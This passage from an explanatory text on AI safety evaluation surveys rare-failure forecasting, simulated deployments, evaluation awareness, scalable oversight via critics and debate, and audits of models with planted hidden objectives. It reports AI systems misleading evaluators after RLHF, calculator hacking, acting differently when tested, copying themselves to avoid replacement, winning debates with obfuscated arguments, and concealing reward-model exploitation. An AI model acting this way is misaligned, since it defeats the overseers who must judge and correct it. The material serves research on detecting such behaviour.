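Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict risk in a large deployment from a small test. For each test query they estimate the elicitation probability $p$, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that in many cases the top scores will lie close to a line:

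$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b,$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten scores and extend the line. A test with 1,000 queries shows how the risk grows from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000, and the line then gives a forecast for the worst in 100,000.

Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Across all the test sizes tried for misuse, this fell to 72%, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates can cause false alarms and waste auditors' time.

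Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they used in testing. A popular system receives billions of queries a day, so using the method there would mean extrapolating well past the range they checked. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. This is the assumption most likely to fail, and they acknowledge that they haven't studied what happens when users adapt.

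Angell and colleagues instead estimate the risk for a single query. They build an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, then draw samples from the copy. Because the copy misbehaves more often than the original, they use importance sampling to correct the estimate, weighting each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For example, if 200 of 1,000 samples from the copy are harmful and each of those has a weight of 0.0005, the estimate for the original model is $200 \times 0.0005 / 1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000. The team could estimate probabilities of about that size with 500 samples, while ordinary sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many to do as well.

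A quick test can miss a lot of harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 313 harmful requests once each and gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by training the copy's parameters to make the event more likely, while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, theirs doesn't need examples of the event. They tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities down to one in a billion. In the best case, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy. The estimates were still rough. For the rarest events in the smaller of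 the two models, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Both models were tiny by current standards, because checking the method requires an enormous number of samples.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that does not need the copy. It samples only from the original model, but periodically shifts sampling effort towards unfinished outputs whose internal signals suggest they are heading for a failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field "still in its infancy", which seems fair because most of the models in these experiments are small.

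All these methods need someone to define the failure in advance and provide a way to recognise it. Yang and colleagues write the definition as a function that returns 1 if the event occurs in an output and 0 if it doesn't. Such a function could detect that an agent has deleted a database, but no one could write one that detects whether a timetable will cause infections unless they already knew how the infections arise. The methods help with the first of the four conditions, because they make rare outputs appear more often, but they don't involve waiting for consequences, measuring them or working out which are harmful. Angell and colleagues add that the models they use as judges are fallible, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that a judge fails to detect.

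### Rehearsing a release on old conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI test new models without a complete list of failures. They take real conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed, and graders then estimate how common each known kind is. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the results with the earlier estimates.

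Their study covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour. Forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated. Where a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where they could compare it with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests were right 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model did at least as well on average as the simulation, mainly because many rates hardly changed.

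The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The team attributes most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and thinks better engineering could remove many such errors. A developer who relied on that forecast would have greatly underestimated the rate of a behaviour the company already knew about.

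Testing can also miss rare failures. The team set out to detect new misbehaviour that occurs in at least about 0.003% of conversations, or 300 cases a day in a system that handles ten million conversations daily. They acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million; the failure would have about a 10% chance of appearing.

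Each simulated conversation also ends with the new model's reply. If a manager asks for a timetable and the model writes one, the graders can judge the text, but no hospital uses it, so they cannot see whether it would leave instruments waiting. The simulation can therefore reveal unwanted behaviour that is visible in the reply, but not harm that develops afterwards. Letting the model act on live systems would show more of the consequences, but as Williams and colleagues point out, the harms they want to forecast could then occur during the evaluation.

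The simulation does reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When the team showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own behaviour and asked where they came from, it classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. It classified simulated conversations as tests at rates much closer to the rate for real ones.

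A model can recognise a test without acting on it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% of samples in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. These rates may differ for OpenAI's newer models. A model could also behave differently in tests without any plan to mislead, for instance if it learned in training that exam-like questions call for extra care. Whether or not it planned to mislead, the evaluator would be measuring how it behaves in tests. Volkswagen created the same problem deliberately by programming its engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Regulators caught this partly by testing cars on the road, according to a guess in Cold Takes, and replaying real conversations to a model is a similar idea.

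### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety assessments resemble real use even less. The model reads a few sentences describing a situation, then judges an action or chooses what it would do. In one example, the model is a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that questionnaires can't show how safe an AI agent is. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model information, memory and tools. Anyone who infers an agent's safety from a questionnaire assumes that the model's answers carry over to its behaviour in a scaffold, and that this behaviour carries over across the situations it will meet in the real world.

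They concentrate on the assumption about scaffolds and give four reasons to doubt it. An agent receives a long, messy stream of information instead of a short description. It builds complex actions out of many small steps, some of which look harmless on their own, instead of picking from a few options. It reacts to the results of its earlier actions. The scaffold also changes how the model reasons, by prompting it to plan and storing what it has learned.

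The difference in inputs is closely related to the explicitness problem. In one of the paper's examples, a questionnaire states that the model's developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. The corresponding agent receives an email about an upgrade among messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a list of files. It has to pick out the fact that matters and work out what it implies, whereas the questionnaire states both. A scheduler that answers "no" when asked whether it would delay sterilisation to shorten waiting times may still delay it, because no one in the hospital will ever put the choice to it in those words.

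Some direct evidence suggests that a model's answers can differ from its actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which language models usually refused harmful requests in conversation, while agents built from the same models often carried them out. In another study, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat evaluations but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments in which tools or a scaffold made a model much better at answering questions or solving puzzles, but these are less relevant because a more capable agent could have the same priorities as before.

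They accept that the evidence is preliminary and the question remains open. Their criticism doesn't apply to every use of a questionnaire. If a researcher wants to know whether a model can predict people's moral judgements, asking it is a reasonable way to find out. A bad answer can also be a useful warning, much as one failure counts for more than many successes. Researchers make a mistake when they treat good answers as evidence of safe actions without first checking that the two are related. Psychologists have to do the same check for personality questionnaires, whose scores should correlate with how people behave.

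Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also distinguish outputs from outcomes but set the distinction aside. Safety depends on the consequences of a system's actions, and someone would still have to work those out even with a perfect record of its behaviour.

### Failures that nobody can afford to test for

Some harms are too serious to test for directly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this challenge "generalization without room for mistakes". He is concerned with advanced AI systems that will have real opportunities to escape human control, and that people are relying on to turn those opportunities down. Developers can train and test such a system on inputs where bad behaviour would do limited damage. But they can't check what it does with a real opportunity unless they give it one, and if it then takes control, they can't try again.

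Carlsmith thinks that getting a system to behave well in situations where it hasn't been tested might not be so hard on its own. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. A system also only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every conceivable one.

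He lists five things that make the problem harder for AI:

- Even on safe inputs, people may be unable to tell whether the system behaved well, perhaps because its actions are too complicated to follow.
- They may be able to recognise good behaviour without being able to get the system to produce it reliably.
- Some inputs are harmless but unavailable, such as those that would arise after someone had cured cancer, or too expensive to collect in large numbers, such as tasks that take many months.
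- The system may actively work against the tests.
- Nobody can see well enough how it reaches its decisions.

Only one of these difficulties, the system working against the tests, requires the system to be hostile. The difficulty of judging behaviour on safe inputs is the comprehensibility problem, and it affects training as well as testing, because developers who can't recognise cheating may reward it. According to Carlsmith, a flawed reward might produce a system that sometimes cheats on its tasks, but it is an open question whether such a system would also try to take over when it could.

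Carlsmith is also more optimistic about behavioural testing than this list may suggest. Experiments on people are slow, expensive and limited by ethics and law, whereas researchers can quickly test an AI system on a huge range of inputs. When they find worrying behaviour, they can vary the input one detail at a time to isolate the cause. They can also repeat all these tests after each change to the training. He expects that AI systems may soon undergo much more behavioural testing than people do, even for positions of great trust. This seems plausible, and it is a good reason for developers to test much more than they do now.

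Testing becomes harder as systems become more capable. A system that is better at hacking or manipulation has dangerous options in more situations, so fewer inputs are safe to test. A developer could therefore have the least evidence about the system that most needs testing. Staged deployment can make each step smaller, and good behaviour on the first dangerous inputs is meaningful evidence about the method that produced the system. But Carlsmith stresses that each later step to new kinds of dangerous input is also a first attempt.

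Carlsmith's confidence in Bob presumably comes from more than Bob's clean record, because nearly everyone has a clean record, including most people who later commit murder. He also knows a great deal about people in general, and about why someone like Bob wouldn't want to kill a friend. Carlsmith hopes that enough experiments will produce theories of AI behaviour that can play the same role, but he says researchers currently know much less about AI psychology than about human psychology.

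## Helping the evaluator with critics, debate and simulated outcomes

When testing can't show whether a plan is safe, someone has to read the plan and judge it. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep human judgement reliable on work that people can't check unaided. Before voting, the hospital board could have a critic model point out flaws in the timetable, watch two models debate it, or use a simulator to see what would probably happen under it.

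### How often people approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often unaided people approve wrong answers, and whether training a model on human approval increases that rate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

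The team recruited 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, to judge answers to questions about long passages. Each question had two possible answers, and the model argued for the one it chose. Evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Each group judged outputs on 250 questions, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

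| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong judgements before RLHF | Wrong judgements after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general user preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

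The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both times. Overall, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, although the outputs were correct hardly more often. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance.

The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators therefore relied on running a few simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the program the model wrote after training passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the program from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. When the team rewarded models for correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often.

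Later work questions how much of this effect RLHF would normally cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the study's code. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the text that remained, and the reward model was never given the passage. Training could therefore reward an argument for sounding good, but not for being right. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full passages to both the reward model and the model being trained, and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

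They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that deception can result when evaluators see only part of what happens. Wen's team told them that the limited information was intentional, because human evaluators often lack information too.

The study is therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but the critique doesn't undermine the human error rates. Even before RLHF, paid and motivated evaluators misjudged 31–43% of outputs. They were under time pressure and would presumably have done better with a day for each question, but the hypothetical hospital board has only one afternoon.

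### What each aid does

| | Critic model | Debate | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A plan or answer | A claim about a plan or answer | A plan or piece of advice |
| Process | A model looks for flaws | Two models dispute the claim, moving to ever smaller points | A model predicts what would follow |
| Output | A list of alleged flaws | One small point for the evaluator to settle | A predicted outcome to rate |
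| Fails when | The critic misses the flaw, or raises too many false alarms | Neither debater can find the flaw | The simulator leaves out the harmful chain |

### A critic that points out flaws

A critic addresses the explicitness problem. If it writes "used instruments will wait three hours longer", the board sees the missing fact and can ask the sterilisation staff about it. The critic may even have information that the system under review lacks. The simple scheduler has no data on sterilisation, but a critic trained on medical texts might still generate a question about it.

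The error rates for programs suggest how good a critic has to be. After RLHF, evaluators approved 47.9% of the wrong programs. Suppose a critic finds a real bug in a fraction $d$ of wrong programs, independently of whether people would have caught them, and evaluators always reject a program when it does. They then approve $47.9\% \times (1-d)$ of the wrong programs. Finding bugs in 38% of them would bring the rate back to its level before RLHF, but reducing it to 5% would require finding bugs in about 90%.

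A critic could also find 38% of the wrong programs and make no difference, if people would have rejected all of them anyway. Researchers therefore need to test critics on the errors that people miss. Wen and colleagues note that a 2022 study by Saunders and others tested model-written critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but that most work on AI assistance for evaluators lacks such a test.

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose 5 of 100 timetables are harmful, and a critic flags 4 of those along with 19 of the 95 harmless ones. A board that refuses every flagged timetable avoids four harmful ones but loses 19 harmless ones. It can do better by investigating each flag, but that takes time and expertise, which were already scarce. Training can add to the problem, because rewarding a critic whenever the board accepts its criticism can teach it to make weak objections sound serious.

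### Two models and a judge

In a debate, the system and the critic can reply to each other. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. One model writes the code, and another, the critic, claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the critic objects to a single step, which calls a library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the version in use differs from that documentation. A person can now look up the version and decide which model is right without reading the rest of the code.

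Debate could help with both problems. The opponent has a reason to mention the harmful fact, and the argument then narrows to something the evaluator can understand. If the two models disagreed about the infections, the board might only have to find out how many trays the sterilisation room can handle in an hour.

Narrowing matters because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version of a computation that people could judge may be far too long to write out, even when the AI system's own version is short. If a claim rests on ten subclaims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, there are a million small claims at the bottom. A debate follows one path down and ends at one of them. The original 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with limited computing power can reach correct answers to much harder problems this way, but the proof assumed debaters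 with unlimited computing power.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tried debate with human debaters and judges, and dishonest debaters found several ways to win. They avoided precise answers, or made an ambiguous statement early on and later picked whichever meaning suited them. The team changed the rules in response. One new rule, for debates between models, lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made a statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so a dishonest debater has to settle the details of its story in advance or risk contradicting itself.

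Experiments with language models as both debaters and judges have shown some positive signs on standard datasets, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues. It is less clear what happens when the debaters are much more capable than the judge.

### When the overseer falls further behind

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and measures capability with Elo ratings, which are used to predict results in chess. In ordinary Elo, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1 point in 11 games. The study converts general capability into a separate rating for each oversight game, so a 400-point gap in general capability can matter more in one game than in another.

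The study then considers a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. For a general gap of 400 points, it puts the chance of success at:

| Oversight game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances are lower still when the overseen system is stronger. These numbers come from applying a theory to trends fitted in the four games, so they are rough estimates despite the decimal places. Debate does much better than the rest, but it would still fail almost half the time. If a developer had to cross three such gaps, each with an independent 51.7% chance of success, the chance of crossing all three would be about 14%.

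### Knowing there is a flaw without being able to find it

Barnes and Christiano also found a tactic that their new rules could not stop. For example, one debater might defend the hospital's timetable with an argument of 1,000 plausible steps. The conclusion depends on every step, and exactly one is wrong. The honest debater has good independent evidence that infections will rise, so it knows that the argument contains a mistake, but not where. If it challenges ten steps at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the wrong one. To have a 95% chance, it would have to challenge 950.

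In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater can build an argument from subclaims whose truth it doesn't know. Questioning the debater then doesn't reveal the mistake, because the debater may not know where it is either.

A judge who distrusts every long argument that an opponent calls flawed will also distrust correct ones. Some correct arguments also have 1,000 steps, and a dishonest opponent can claim, just as the honest debater did, that there must be a mistake somewhere. Every step of the correct argument is right, but so are 999 of the 1,000 steps in the flawed one. The judge can hardly tell the two apart without checking nearly every step, which the debate was supposed to avoid.

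A debater can be sure that an argument has a flaw and still be unable to find it, which is common with large numbers. A computer can quickly establish that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime without finding any of its factors. If someone argues that the number has no factor below some value $X$ and none above it, one of the two claims must be false, but identifying which one could require factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because it looks unlike an honest proof. They were more worried by their physics questions, for which, as far as they could tell, they could always construct obfuscated arguments. Some of the honest arguments had more than 20 parts before anyone had fully expanded them, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small point to favour the honest side.

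They trace the difficulty to how experts know things. An expert may be right to be 90% confident because of concepts and instincts built up over years of cases. Justifying that confidence in steps a layperson can verify may take an enormous argument that looks nothing like the expert's own reasoning, and the expert is no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in that argument. A model that has learned from millions of examples may be in the same position.

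### Making the other side find the error

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues move the burden of finding an error to the side that made the argument:

1. The prover claims an answer, and the estimator gives a probability for it.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right.
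5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In each round, the prover's reward is proportional to

$$a\,(v - \hat p),$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability for the claim under discussion, and $a$ is 1 if the prover calls it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, $v$ is 1 if the human judge accepts the claim and 0 if not. In earlier rounds, the estimator's new probabilities for the subclaims determine $v$, so the prover can profit when the estimator contradicts itself.

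In a simplified version of the 1,000-step argument, the prover puts all the steps forward at once. The estimator knows that one step is wrong but not which, so it gives each step a probability of 99.9% and the whole argument a probability near zero. If the prover picks a step and calls 99.9% too low, it gains 0.001 when the step is right, which happens 999 times in 1,000, and loses 0.999 when the step is wrong. On average it gains nothing. The estimator therefore defeats the argument without finding the flaw, because the prover can't show that any of the probabilities is unreasonable.

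An estimator could try to defeat correct arguments in the same way, by doubting every step a little. The theorem therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is fairly small.

A finding supported by a majority of studies can be very stable. Suppose 800 of 1,200 studies find that a drug works. At least 200 of the 800 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho$ is 4. If each study has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 0.4%, even if the errors tend to occur together. A chain of 1,000 necessary steps has a $\rho$ of 1,000, because one error is enough to break it. With the same 0.1% doubt about each step, the estimator could consistently assign a 100% chance to the chain failing.

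Under the theorem's assumptions, a prover trained to equilibrium answers correctly almost all the time. The prover must be able to answer every subquestion its argument raises and have a stable way of splitting up the problem, and the people who judge the final points must be right. Training must also produce an estimator that responds well to whatever the prover does. The proof shows that such an estimator exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover, if each claim splits into only a few subclaims. It doesn't show how to find one, because the procedure in the proof uses the correct answers.

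If the honest argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it. Wrong arguments still lose on average, so an evaluator would refuse some good plans but would not approve more bad ones. Unfortunately, the claim "this timetable harms nobody" looks unstable, because it has the same structure as the long chain: it is false if even one of 1,000 possible harms is real.

Stability also affects how many debates training requires. The number needed for a useful signal grows with $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. For ten rounds, $\rho^d$ is about 58 if $\rho$ is 1.5 and 1,024 if $\rho$ is 2. Halving a chain of 1,024 necessary steps ten times gives a $\rho$ of 2, so debate would save little or no work over checking every step of such a chain.

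Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments but recommend ways to run them. Their main theorem was initially wrong because of how it defined stability, an error that three of them later found and corrected. The team says a full safety argument based on debate would have many more gaps to fill, including systematic mistakes by the human judges. The protocol is best seen as a precise account of when debate could work, and researchers still have to find out whether real arguments about real plans meet its conditions.

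### Showing the evaluator what happens next

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) helps the evaluator earlier, with predicting consequences. People who rate advice as soon as they receive it have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences their guess. In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely says that two of the three on offer have it. The customer is pleased with the advice at first and discovers the error only when the television arrives.

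In the proposed method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the evaluator rates the chatbot's advice only after its outcome has been simulated. Once the chatbot has given its advice, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a world model (a model that predicts what will happen) simulates the result. During training, a language model played the customer, the evaluator and the world model.

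The team then tested two chatbots on 200 people. Both started from the same model and had the same kind of training, but one learned from immediate ratings and the other from ratings with hindsight. Participants shopped for a product with a required feature, which only the chatbot could look up. They rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase had the feature, and then rated the chatbot again.

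| Result | Immediate ratings | Ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with less if the customer paid more than necessary. On average, customers of the first chatbot would therefore have been better off buying nothing. Their first ratings did not reveal this, since ratings were about the same for both chatbots.

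The simulator doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. Liang and colleagues withhold the chatbot's words from the simulator, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. This works because a television's resolution, for example, doesn't depend on what the chatbot says about it.

A hospital timetable is a harder case because the simulator must take the timetable as input. A search will then favour timetables for which the simulator predicts better results than they would produce, as happened with the Doom controller. Hindsight simulation removes the reward for describing a plan misleadingly, but it still rewards choosing a plan whose results the simulator overestimates.

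The simulator must also model the chain of events that causes the harm. If it models theatres, surgeons and waiting lists but not the sterilisation room, the board will see a simulated year of shorter waits and may approve the timetable with more confidence than before. In the shopping study, the researchers knew that the required feature was what mattered, so they could tell customers about it directly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may miss complicated causes and effects over a long period, and suggest simulations that adapt to the situation.

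### Is checking easier than producing?

Critics and debate both rely on the idea that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. Sometimes this is obviously true, as with factorising large numbers. The debate about the software change ended with a question that a person could answer in a minute, although writing the code required far more skill.

Evaluating an output is not always easier than producing it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues remark that reading code to find bugs is hard, and the students in Wen's study misjudged nearly half the programs a model wrote after RLHF, even though they could run them. In the informed oversight problem, a shortcut that takes one query to use may take $2^{80}$ queries to detect.

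It is far easier to show that a timetable is harmful than that it is harmless. This matters because the theorem on prover-estimator debate covers only problems in which both a "yes" and a "no" have a proof short enough to check with the help of human judgement. There is such a proof when a timetable is harmful, but there may not be one when it is harmless, unless the hospital is simple enough for someone to list everything the timetable could affect.

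How the work was produced also matters. A few simple tests are a reasonable check on a program written by an honest beginner, whose mistakes are usually easy to trigger, but a much worse check on one written by a model rewarded in training for passing such tests.

However, the checker can improve too. If developers build the critic from the same model as the planner and give it the same data, the critic will gain knowledge and skill whenever the planner does. This is a good reason to doubt that the gap between planner and checker must keep growing. But the critic's knowledge helps the board only if the critic uses it in its answers, and training a critic to convince people doesn't guarantee that it will.

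### Tasks with a known answer

Almost all the experiments here use tasks with a known answer. The questions about passages had answers that several people had agreed on without a time limit, and the programs had an average of 34 tests each. The shopping study had a table of product features. Researchers need answers or checks like these to count mistakes. Without them, researchers could measure only whether an aid made evaluators more confident or more likely to agree.

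Judging a plan with open-ended consequences is a different task, because the evaluator has to decide which consequences to look into and how to weigh them. An aid that helps people answer "Does this television have 8K resolution?" may not help a board that hasn't thought to ask about instruments.

Researchers could get closer to the real task by hiding harms in otherwise sensible plans and comparing how many evaluators find with and without an aid. But somebody would already have thought of these harms, so they would be easier to spot than the ones a search might find. Old plans would be a fairer test. Evaluators could judge timetables that hospitals adopted years ago, half of them with a critic or a simulator to help, and the researchers could compare the verdicts with the hospitals' later records. They would have to make sure the assisting models had never seen those records, which is hard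 with models trained on much of the internet.

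## Evidence from inside the system

An evaluator can also ask why a system chose its plan. The reason exists before the plan has any effects, and it can help her predict what the system will do in situations nobody has tested. The two hypothetical schedulers in the hospital trial propose the same timetable in August, although only one gives any weight to infections. If the board could establish that difference directly, it wouldn't have to wait until the sterilisation room was busy to learn which scheduler it had bought.

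### Testing what the developers understand

In 2023, Evan Hubinger argued in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* that evaluators should test how well developers understand a model, as well as how the model behaves. He was fairly comfortable with behavioural tests of what a model can do, because training a model on a task rewards its best performance and so makes an ability very hard to hide. He saw no comparable way to expose bad values. A model that only pretends to share its developers' goals already does well on tests of good behaviour, so more training gives it no incentive to reveal its real goals.

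Hubinger thought that checking a model for deception could be harder than avoiding it, because testers have to outwit a capable opponent, while developers who prevent a model from becoming deceptive may never face one. He also worried that if people came to equate passing behavioural tests with being safe, companies would have little reason to do anything more.

Under his proposal, a developer would have to show that it knew what kind of model its training had produced, and why. The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable. Developers could meet it by any method, including ones that don't involve looking inside the model.

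Hubinger acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure understanding or how much would be enough. One candidate measure is causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of a model by replacing the internal activity that the explanation leaves out as irrelevant and checking whether the behaviour stays the same. But an explanation that includes the whole model as relevant passes automatically, because there is nothing to replace. A commenter replied that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was experimenting with a penalty for larger explanations. Correctly predicting a model's behaviour doesn't prove understanding either, since a developer could do that by training a similar model and observing it.

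In follow-up comments, Hubinger suggests asking developers to remove a fault only by deleting training data. Success would show that they knew something about what the model had learned from which examples. Retraining a large model would cost too much, so this test would need a cheaper approximation. He also considers requiring developers to explain every failure after it happens. This standard would be demanding, but as a form of retrospective evaluation, it helps only while people can recover from the failures.

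### Changing the situation to find the reason

Analysts can learn something about a system's reasons without examining its internals, by changing one feature of its situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes. In the DeepMind technical report *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) show why ordinary observation can't replace such experiments.

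In one of their examples, an agent walks through a T-shaped maze to collect a pill at the left or right end. The floor is either sand or grass. Agent A trained only in mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. Agent B trained with all four combinations of floor and pill position. The analysts first watched both agents in mazes like those in A's training. Then they moved the pill at random, without changing the floor.

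| Chance that the agent goes left | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| The pill is on the left, with its usual floor | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| The analysts decide that the pill is on the left, whatever the floor | 0.536 | 0.996 |

The first row is an ordinary conditional probability, $P(\text{left} \mid \text{pill left})$. In the second row, "do" marks that the analysts place the pill themselves, which breaks its link with the floor. The two floors are equally common, so the result is a simple average:

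$$P(\text{left} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{pill left})) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{left} \mid \text{pill left, sand}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{left} \mid \text{pill left, grass}).$$

When the pill is on the left, agent A nearly always goes left if the floor is sand but rarely does if it is grass, so averaged over the two floors, it goes left about half the time. It has learned to follow the floor and ignore the pill. Nobody could have discovered this by watching the agent in its usual mazes, because there the floor and the pill always indicated the same direction.

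An analyst could test the hospital's scheduler in a similar way, by giving it a description of the same hospital with a sterilisation room at full capacity and seeing whether it still closed the gaps. This test takes minutes and harms nobody, but she would think of it only if she already suspected sterilisation. Similarly, Déletang and colleagues point out that moving the pill in the maze reveals that something is wrong with agent A, but working out that the floor is responsible can be much harder.

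Automation can make the guessing cheaper. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which one language model looks for unexpected behaviour in another, then runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain it, each with an edited prompt. For example, Google's model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a simple random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors. A full investigation costs about $1–2, so a developer could afford thousands. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, and they rely on the measured effect of each edit instead.

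### Auditing models with planted secrets

Interpretability tools analyse the numbers inside a model. One of them, the sparse autoencoder, splits the model's internal activity into a large set of features, each of which tends to be active on a particular kind of text. To test whether such tools help, researchers plant a secret in a model and ask others to discover it.

Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models used in RLHF and to conceal that it was doing so. For instance, it would add unrequested film recommendations because the reward models supposedly scored them highly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three detected it.

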